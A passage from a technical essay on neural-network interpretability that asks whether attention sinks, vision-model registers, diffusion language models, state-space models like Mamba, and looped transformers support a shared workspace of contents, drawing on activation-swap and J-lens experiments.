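This isolation also helps explain the massive activations. The first token's attention weight on itself is always 1, so each attention layer applies a fixed matrix to it whatever the prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first.

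*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) ended this isolation by lifting the mask for the first token in one layer while the model reads the prompt. The first token can then collect information from the whole prompt, and all later layers and tokens can read the result. The method needs no training. It was tested on four models that were asked to reason step by step both with and without it, and it raised their average accuracy on four sets of questions about images by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. It also shifted some attention from the first token to tokens with content.

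This shows that a summary at the first token need not harm a model and may help it, though the improvement might have come from the weaker sink alone rather than from the summary's content. Inserting the summary of a different prompt would separate the two explanations. The benefit may also depend on the task, since Zhu and colleagues note that on questions about video and sound, an earlier method, OutRo, gained only marginally from lifting the mask.

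### Sinks later in the text

The causal mask allows a full stop to collect information about the preceding sentence. In Pythia, full stops and commas held information about people's moods, and later positions used it. If a full stop is also an attention sink, it could in principle be a hub for all later positions.

Massive activations make this harder, because they weaken a stream's other contents when a layer rescales it. Suppose a stream has 4,096 dimensions with typical values of 0.2, which gives it a length of about 13. A massive activation of 2,000 makes it about 150 times as long, so rescaling shrinks everything else by a further factor of 150. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors at different sinks become nearly identical after rescaling, even when their other contents differ.

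If a full stop has no massive activations, its contents stay large enough to read. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, so later ones could still hold summaries. In other models, including Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, massive activations also occur at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

*Attention Sinks: A 'Catch, Tag, Release' Mechanism for Embeddings* (2025) provides the best evidence that later sinks carry information. In one head with two sinks, tokens that attended to the same sink received a similar addition to their streams, which works like a tag. The resulting groups were still visible in deeper layers, where components can use the tag to identify which tokens belong together. A hub would need to deliver much more than group membership, and the grouping alone does not show that the sinks had collected any information from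 the text.

### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers are a better place to look for hubs because they usually have no causal mask, so any token can receive information from all the others and send information to them. They divide an image into patches, with one token for each, and an extra class token collects a representation of the whole image.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2, a large image model from Meta, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens mostly lay in uniform background areas. A simple classifier could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from one such token 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. These tokens also held less information about their own patch and its place in the image than ordinary tokens did.

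Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. For this purpose, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The unusually long patch vectors disappeared, and a method for locating objects with the model's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark.

The classifiers show that global information is present at the long patch tokens, but not that the network uses it. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this in DINOv2 models with registers by replacing every register, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This should have removed everything specific to the image from the registers. In the largest model, classification accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

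Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) compared several replacements in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. The table shows their results for a small version of DINOv3. Segmentation means labelling each part of an image.

| What replaced the registers | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal operation) | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
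| Their averages | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

If the only test had been replacing the registers with zeros, they would have looked like an indispensable hub. The other rows suggest that the network needs plausible vectors in those positions, but not necessarily the image's own. The method can detect dependence on content, because replacing the class token with its average reduced classification to chance.

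Larger models may rely more on registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, let the class token in the last layer attend to only the registers or only the patches. In small DINOv2 models, the patches alone reproduced the class token's usual output almost perfectly. In the largest model, the registers alone came closer to that output than the patches alone did.

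A register's vectors can look the same for every image when they are not, because a few huge coordinates can dominate their cosine similarity. In the largest model, the cosine similarity between one register's vectors for different images averaged 0.9989. Suppose two vectors share one coordinate of 100, and their remaining parts each have length 3 and are at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is 0.9991, yet later layers could ignore the shared coordinate and use the rest.

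This result seems to conflict with the unchanged 87.0%, which came from a model of the same size. One possible explanation is that the class token collects information in its own stream over many layers. Lappe and Giese left that stream out of their comparison, but the accuracy test included it. So the registers might supply much of what the class token reads in the last layer without being necessary for classification.

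### Global appearance without the objects

Registers may carry a narrower kind of information that classification hardly needs. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found features in DINOv2 that are active only at registers and seem to represent lighting and motion blur.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct images from the patches and four registers. They then altered an image's colours and gave the decoder the registers from the altered image with the patches from the original. The average colour of the reconstruction moved about halfway towards that of the altered image, while a classifier's response to the image barely changed. When given only the registers, the decoder recovered some of the colour and texture but lost most of the objects and their layout.

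These swaps show that registers contain specific information that another network can use. But Drexlin and colleagues trained the decoder to read them, so the results do not show that DINOv2's own layers use the same information.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied what sinks send within the network. If a head gives almost all its weight to a sink but adds almost nothing to the streams, the sink's value vector must be close to zero, and the sink is a no-op. If the value vector is of ordinary size, all the tokens that attend to the sink receive nearly the same addition, which Fesser and colleagues call a broadcast. The largest DINOv2 model had both kinds of sink. When the model had registers, most sinks at registers were no-ops and a smaller group were broadcasts.

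"Broadcast" is a weaker term here than in global workspace theory, because a sink could add the same information to other tokens for every image. Fesser and colleagues found that replacing a broadcasting sink's value with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's. Much of what these sinks send may therefore be generic.

Still, vision models seem to have some use for shared communication. When Fesser and colleagues added gates, the no-op sinks they could detect disappeared, but broadcasting sinks became more common. Adding a separate global pathway reduced the broadcasting sinks. Designers can also use registers for shared communication. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images of a scene, uses registers to collect information from each image and exchange it with the others.

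### What a swap at a sink would have to show

Deleting a sink and seeing the network break does not show that the sink is a hub, because the network may have relied on it only for a constant value. A useful test compares three changes to the sink's value vector while holding the attention weights fixed, so that no other token receives extra weight.

| New value at the sink | If it is a no-op | If it is a constant bias | If it is a hub |
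|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Little effect | Damage | Damage |
| Its average over many inputs | Little effect | Little effect | Loss of information about this input |
| Its value from another input | Little effect | Little effect | Answers follow the other input |

The last of these changes does nothing at a beginning marker under causal masking, because the two values are identical. This rules out the marker as a hub in an ordinary language model without an experiment.

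Researchers would have to run the test on a full stop. They could use a passage that implies both a country and a person's mood, and replace the full stop's values with those from a passage that differs in both. If the full stop is a hub, later answers about the country and the mood should both follow the second passage. Researchers should also make the swap separately in the heads that treat the full stop as a sink and in those that attend to it only for some queries. If the answers change only when the swap is made in the second group, the full stop holds a summary, but its role as a sink plays no part in passing that summary on.

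If registers act as hubs, swapping them between images should change several of the original network's outputs, such as the objects it recognises and the boundaries it draws between them. In Parodi and colleagues' experiments, swapping in registers from other images changed classification and segmentation by no more than about a percentage point. Colour and brightness did follow the swapped registers in Drexlin and colleagues' reconstructions, so the next step would be to test whether any of DINOv2's own layers respond to those registers in the same way.

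## What encoders, diffusion models and state-space models show

An ordinary language model has a causal mask, a cache that grows with the text, and a single pass up the layers. Experiments on such models alone cannot show which of these features keeps the model's contents together or apart. Encoders and diffusion language models have no causal mask, and diffusion models also process the whole text many times. State-space models replace the cache with a state of fixed size, and looped transformers send their results through the same layers again.

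The comparison is rough because trained models also differ in size, data and purpose. It is most useful where it separates properties that ordinary language models combine, such as whether positions can read each other and whether they end up with the same content.

### Encoders

BERT, an encoder that Google published in 2018, learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. It therefore has no causal mask, so information about the dog can reach "Maria" and vice versa. The state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ can affect the state at position $j$ after layer $m$ whenever $\ell < m$, whichever position comes first in the text.

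This removes two objections to treating the whole context as one workspace. Every position can pass information between any two others, and the layers form an ordinary timeline, because everything in one layer can affect everything in the next.

All positions in an encoder have the same reach, so none is a bottleneck, and nothing in the design makes them hold the same contents. An encoder also stops after its last layer, so it doesn't write words and then read them back as input.

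The closest measurements come from *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, in which Huang and Wang fitted a J-lens to the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-8B and read single image patches. In a kitchen photograph, patches over the fruit gave "banana" and "apple", and patches over a mug gave "cup". In a desk scene, the patches over a plant pot gave "cup" at layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25. Vision encoders usually have no causal mask, so these results suggest that contents can stay local even when every position can attend to every other.

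The maps exaggerate the separation somewhat because they label each patch with only the best match from a short list of names. A patch labelled "banana" might also represent the cup, but more weakly. Preserving where things are is also useful in an encoder that supplies a language model. BERT predicts words, so researchers could make the same kind of map for a sentence and see whether "dog" spreads to every position.

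### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a mask marker at every position in the answer. At each step, the network predicts all the missing words at once, with no causal mask. A sampling program accepts some predictions and leaves the other positions masked for the next step. Other diffusion language models start from random words or noisy vectors instead. Google DeepMind and Nvidia have both released diffusion language models, according to Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026).

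Diffusion language models process the text repeatedly, but this provides little of the recurrence that ordinary transformers lack, because very little information passes from one step to the next. Dieleman describes the sampling as stateless, because each step depends only on the current text. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that the program normally discards the vectors from the previous step. Their analysis used answers of 128 tokens written in 64 steps, or two tokens per step. With a vocabulary of 100,000, two tokens carry about 33 bits, plus a few bits for which positions the program filled. As in ordinary generation, each step passes on only the text, but here the new words can affect positions on both sides of them.

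Words enter the text through a process that resembles competition for a workspace. *ParallelBench* (2025) explains that many samplers accept a fixed number of predictions per step, often the most confident ones, while others accept every prediction above a threshold. With a fixed number, the masked positions compete for a few places, and from the next step every position can read the accepted words from the first layer up. An attention head has no such competition, because each of its queries gets a separate result. However, the sampler selects the words by a fixed rule outside the network. The accepted words are also part of the answer and stay in place as others join them, so the text fills up instead of having its contents replaced.

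### Access without agreement

Positions that fill in their words at the same step can fail to agree. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", with two masked positions. Parallel sampling uses

$$q(y_1,y_2 \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the text so far. If both titles are equally likely, the first word should be "Harry" or "Star" with probability one half each, and the second "Potter" or "Wars" with probability one half each. Independent draws then produce a mixed title half of the time. In the paper's example, "Harry Wars" even came out as the most likely answer.

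Both positions can read each other in every layer, but the network has no information about which title is correct, so one half is the right probability for each word. The sampler chooses the words only after the last layer. According to *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tokens updated in the same step cannot condition on each other. Once "Harry" is in the text, the other position can adjust to it.

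The two positions may have the same information about both titles, but nothing makes them commit to the same title within a step. They can therefore share information without the selection that workspace theory describes, in which one content wins a competition and all the processes receive it.

Feeding back more than finished words seems to help. In the same example, feeding the network's provisional predictions back in as "soft tokens" shifted probability towards "Harry Potter". Models that work with noisy vectors often receive their own previous prediction as an extra input. Dieleman reports that this greatly improves them, though it is still unclear why it works so well for language.

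Zhong and colleagues went further and let the first layer attend to the final vectors from the previous step. They tested LLaDA-8B, an open masked diffusion model, with this change on school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 64.75% to 70.13% when they trained only the added parts, and to 79.23% when they trained the whole network. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, and on another set of problems the added parts alone lowered accuracy slightly. Still, the results suggest that the finished words leave out information that the next step could use.

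They had also found that a position's final vector hardly changes from one step to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99 over ten problems. In the ordinary model, the program discards these vectors after each step, so the network must rebuild almost the same ones each time from almost the same text. Similar contents at successive steps are therefore weak evidence of a lasting store, as are similar contents at neighbouring positions.

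### A count that every position has

Diffusion models represent some information about the whole text at every position. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to estimate, from the vector at a single position, what share of the answer the model had already filled in. In LLaDA, the estimates explained more than half of the variance in this share at every layer, at both masked and filled positions. A second model, Dream, gave similar results.

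The model also uses this information. When the researchers shifted the vectors in a late layer towards those typical of a nearly finished answer, the model became more confident in its predictions, and shifting them the other way made it less confident. Random shifts of the same size had no consistent effect.

This is good evidence that one kind of content is available throughout the text. It is weaker evidence of a single store, because each position could estimate the share itself by attending to the mask markers. The shifts covered all positions at once, a limitation they share with most of the swaps on Claude. A shift at layer 6 had also largely disappeared by the final layers, so the network seems to recalculate the share several times across its layers.

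*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes block diffusion, which generates text block by block from left to right and fills in each block by diffusion. Information can flow in both directions between positions within a block, but never from a later block to an earlier one. If this two-way access were enough for a shared workspace, such a model would have one workspace per block.

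### State-space models

In a transformer, a late position can go back to any earlier one and read its keys and values. A state-space model has to rely on a running summary. Each layer keeps a state $s$ and updates it at every token $t$:

$$s_t = A_t\,s_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state remains, and $B_t$ determines what the new token adds. The layer then computes its output $y_t$ from the updated state:

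$$y_t = C_t\,s_t + D_t\,x_t .$$

The matrix $C_t$ reads from the state, while $D_t$ passes some of the input straight through.

Suppose the state is a single number, $A$ is always 0.9, and "dog" adds 1 to the state. Ten tokens later, 35% of that contribution remains, and after a hundred tokens almost none does. Mamba, the best-known family of these models, computes the matrices from the input. At an unimportant word, it can keep $A$ close to 1 and $B$ close to 0, which preserves most of the contribution from "dog".

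A state-space model looks more like a single workspace than seven separate streams do. Within a layer, later processing can use the past only through one state, and all new content has to share that state's limited space, so a new word can overwrite an old one. In a transformer, old words only appear to be evicted, because each new position makes its own selection.

The price is lost detail. A state that can reliably store $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ different pasts. There are $100{,}000^n$ possible sequences of $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so copying any of them exactly requires

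$$b \ge n\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6\,n.$$

If a model's states together stored 10,000 bits, it could copy at most about 600 random tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable and needs far fewer bits per token. A transformer's cache has no such limit. The calculation does not show how close trained models come to the limit.

Two features make the state less like one workspace. A model with 64 layers has 64 states, each summarising the input to its own layer. Information also moves only upwards through the layers, even though the states are recurrent. What layer 40 stores at "dog" can reach layer 40 and higher layers at "was", but it can reach layer 3 only if it changes a word that the model writes.

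### What a J-lens finds in Mamba

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid fitted J-lenses to both the residual streams and the recurrent states of four Mamba models. The lens for the state is the average derivative

$$J^{s}_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $s_{\ell,t}$ is the state of layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $Z$ is the sum of the final-layer streams at the current and later positions. It includes effects that pass through later versions of the state, so it can detect a content that matters only several words on.

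To compare the lenses, the researchers used prompts with a known unspoken step and looked up the best rank that the step reached in any layer. They measured how often it was among the top $k$ words, for $k$ from 1 to 100, and averaged the results on a logarithmic scale. A score of 1 means that the lens always ranked the step first. The scores describe how readable the step is, not how often the model answered correctly. These are the results for Mamba-2:

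| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

The state was more readable than the stream on all six tasks in Mamba-2, five in Mamba-1, five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in another. Adding the two readouts together beat the stream alone on at least five tasks in every model. Scrambling the order of the numbers in Mamba-2's state lowered the score on order of operations from 0.795 to 0.164, so the larger vector alone does not explain the lens's performance. On poetry, the scrambled state still scored 0.049, about half the real state's score.

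The two stores differed on a prompt about what the US state with the Space Needle borders to the north. The prompt didn't name Seattle, but at one layer "Seattle" ranked first in Mamba-2's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual streams, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border" and came back at the final token. This resembles an item that leaves a person's workspace, stays in memory and returns when needed. The pattern did not hold for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, where "May" became readable in the stream near the end but never reached the state's top 100.

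The state therefore seems to work partly as a memory that feeds the current position, much as the cache does in a transformer. Its fixed size makes it a better candidate for a workspace than the cache is, but a capacity limit alone does not show that the state's contents are broadcast.

### Lists, reports and redirected answers

The researchers also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens ranked in its top five. In other tests, they injected a word into the stream or the state and asked the model to name it, or replaced the unspoken step of a two-step question with a different one. They compared the Mamba models with Pythia, an ordinary transformer, and with Nemotron-3.5, an Nvidia hybrid with Mamba-2 and attention layers.

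| Model | Earlier list words readable | Injected word named, from the stream | Injected word named, from the state | Two-step answers redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 7.5 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 6.7 | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 | 7 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 5.9 | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 | 6 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 3.1 | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 | 15 of 90 |
| Pythia | 2.1 | 2 of 99 | no state | 5 of 90 |

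The list results do not show that Mamba stores more than a transformer. The table counts words in the state for models that have one, but words in the residual stream for Pythia, because the lens did not cover Pythia's cache. The count also depends heavily on the method. For Mamba-1 it was 7.5 words, but 0.3 when the lens covered only some of the layers and 18.7 with a different way of counting.

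The reports of injected words are better evidence that the state makes its contents available. In Mamba-3 and Nemotron, a word injected into the state appeared in the answer far more often than a word injected into the stream. Injecting words into the state hardly worked in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, even though the state is just as much a part of their design, and it is unclear why.

Redirecting an answer was harder. The models answered few of the two-step questions correctly even without any edit, from 19 of 90 for Pythia to 49 for Nemotron, which partly explains the low numbers. But the kind of edit mattered as well. The usual swap can reduce the new concept if the vector already contained more of it than of the old one. The researchers therefore tried an edit that always pushes towards the new concept:

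$$x' = x + \lvert x^{\top}a\rvert\,(b-a),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the directions of the old and new concepts. When the task was simply to name a member of a category, this edit put the new word among Mamba-2's five most probable answers in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for the swap. Nemotron went from 130 of 621 to all 621.

On two-step questions, the stronger edit often made a model say the new concept instead of using it to work out the answer. If a question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac", but a model may say "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 cases, while editing the state and the stream together never did. A concept that a model can say is evidently not always available for reasoning, and the theory requires it to be available for both.

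A deletion experiment gives another reason for caution. The researchers removed up to ten of the most active word directions from Mamba-2's state at each position, across the middle half of its layers, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may not have needed those contents in the state, or it may have had other copies in its streams.

Nemotron, a hybrid, is the most interesting case for counting workspaces, because later positions can get information from earlier ones through either a fixed-size state or a growing cache. If the two routes carried different contents to different components, the hybrid could have two workspaces where a pure model has one. The J-lens covered Nemotron's states and streams but not its cache, so nobody has compared the routes yet.

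### Looped transformers

Looped transformers have the re-entry that state-space models lack. At each position, the output of the last layer in a block goes back into the first layer, so upper-layer results can reach lower layers without being turned into words. Biran and colleagues corrected failed two-step answers by manually moving vectors from upper layers to lower ones, and a loop does something similar by design.

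*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two looped transformers, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn has two layers that run once at the start, four that run repeatedly (16 times in this study), and two that run once at the end. Wang and Reid treated each run of a layer as a separate layer and fitted J-lenses to the result.

Ouro needed a second loop to solve a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, and "Italy" in the second, third and fourth.

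But Ouro does not seem to carry "Italy" from loop to loop in the same form. A lens that spanned the boundary between loops failed to detect the concept, although separate lenses detected it on both sides. This is probably because Ouro's training makes the end of every loop readable as a next-word prediction. Each loop therefore converts its results into something close to words, and the next loop uses them to build its own version of the concept.

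Wang and Reid found support for this by replacing a concept, such as a country, and checking whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they edited loops two to four, but in only 21% when they edited loop two alone. When loop-two edits failed, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop and then fell to 44, while the original answer returned to first place. Ouro can't recover from every edit, however. Removing one concept's direction in loop two left all 42 correct answers intact, but removing ten directions at each position left only six.

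Huginn can keep an answer readable over many repetitions, somewhat as a brain sustains a thought, but this seems to depend on receiving the encoded prompt again at every repetition. On an easier question, about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", "Tokyo" appeared by the second or third repetition and stayed readable through all 16. When the researchers cut off the prompt input halfway through, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition.

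That could have happened because Huginn never learned to run without the input. A second experiment avoided this problem by replacing the input with one from a prompt that differed by one word. The final answer switched to fit the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when only the last four repetitions received the new input, and the old answer faded within about two repetitions. "Tokyo" therefore lasted because Huginn kept recomputing it from the prompt. In the neuronal theory, by contrast, the workspace itself sustains a content for a while after the stimulus has gone.

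Neither Ouro nor Huginn had an advantage over Qwen3.6 27B, an ordinary transformer, on tests of flexible use. Edits to a concept worked in 38% of trials on Ouro, 13% on Huginn and 42% on Qwen. Qwen is about ten times as large as Ouro, so these results don't compare the designs fairly, but they do show that a model doesn't need an explicit loop for this kind of access. Ouro's most distinctive success was naming 31% of injected concepts as its first choice, while Huginn and Qwen named none. Wang and Reid connect this with Ouro's training, in which every loop has to produce a readable prediction, rather than with looping itself.

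### The architectures compared

In the table, M marks a measured result and D marks something that follows from the design alone.

| Architecture | Who can receive a content | Capacity limit | Re-entry | Shared contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Higher layers, at the same and later positions (D) | About six unrelated words readable at a position in Claude (M); growing cache (D) | Only through written words (D) | A few heads relay many contents between positions (M) |
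| Encoder | Higher layers, at all positions (D) | No common bottleneck (D) | None (D) | Different objects at different image patches (M) |
| Masked diffusion model | Higher layers, at all positions; every layer once a word is written (D) | Often a few new words per step (D) | Only through written words (D) | Progress readable at every position (M); no joint choice of words within a step (D) |
| State-space model | Same and higher layers at later positions, through one state per layer (D) | Fixed state size (D); about six to eight earlier words readable (M) | Only through written words (D) | Earlier contents readable later, but edits rarely redirect reasoning (M) |
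| Hybrid | Later positions, through a state or a cache (D) | Fixed states and a growing cache (D) | Only through written words (D) | Injected words in the state usually reach a report (M) |
| Looped transformer | Later positions, and lower layers in the next loop (D) | About two list words readable (M) | At every loop (D) | Contents rebuilt in each loop or from the prompt (M) |

The columns on receivers and re-entry are based entirely on each model's design, so they describe what information could do. He and Wu showed with their small networks that training can lead the same channel to carry out quite different computations. The measured capacities cannot be compared across rows because they come from different lenses and thresholds. Another way of counting raised the figure for one looped model from 2.4 to 4.9 words and for the other from 1.8 to 3.6.

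The measurements of shared contents are more informative, but they too come from models that differ in much more than architecture. Researchers could isolate the effect of the mask by training two diffusion models of the same size on the same text, one with full attention and one that fills in short blocks from left to right. They could then change an unspoken content at a single position and count how many other positions change their predictions to match. If access unites the contents, the change should spread further in the model with full attention, including to earlier positions. If the change stays local in both models, the limit comes from what they have learned to share.
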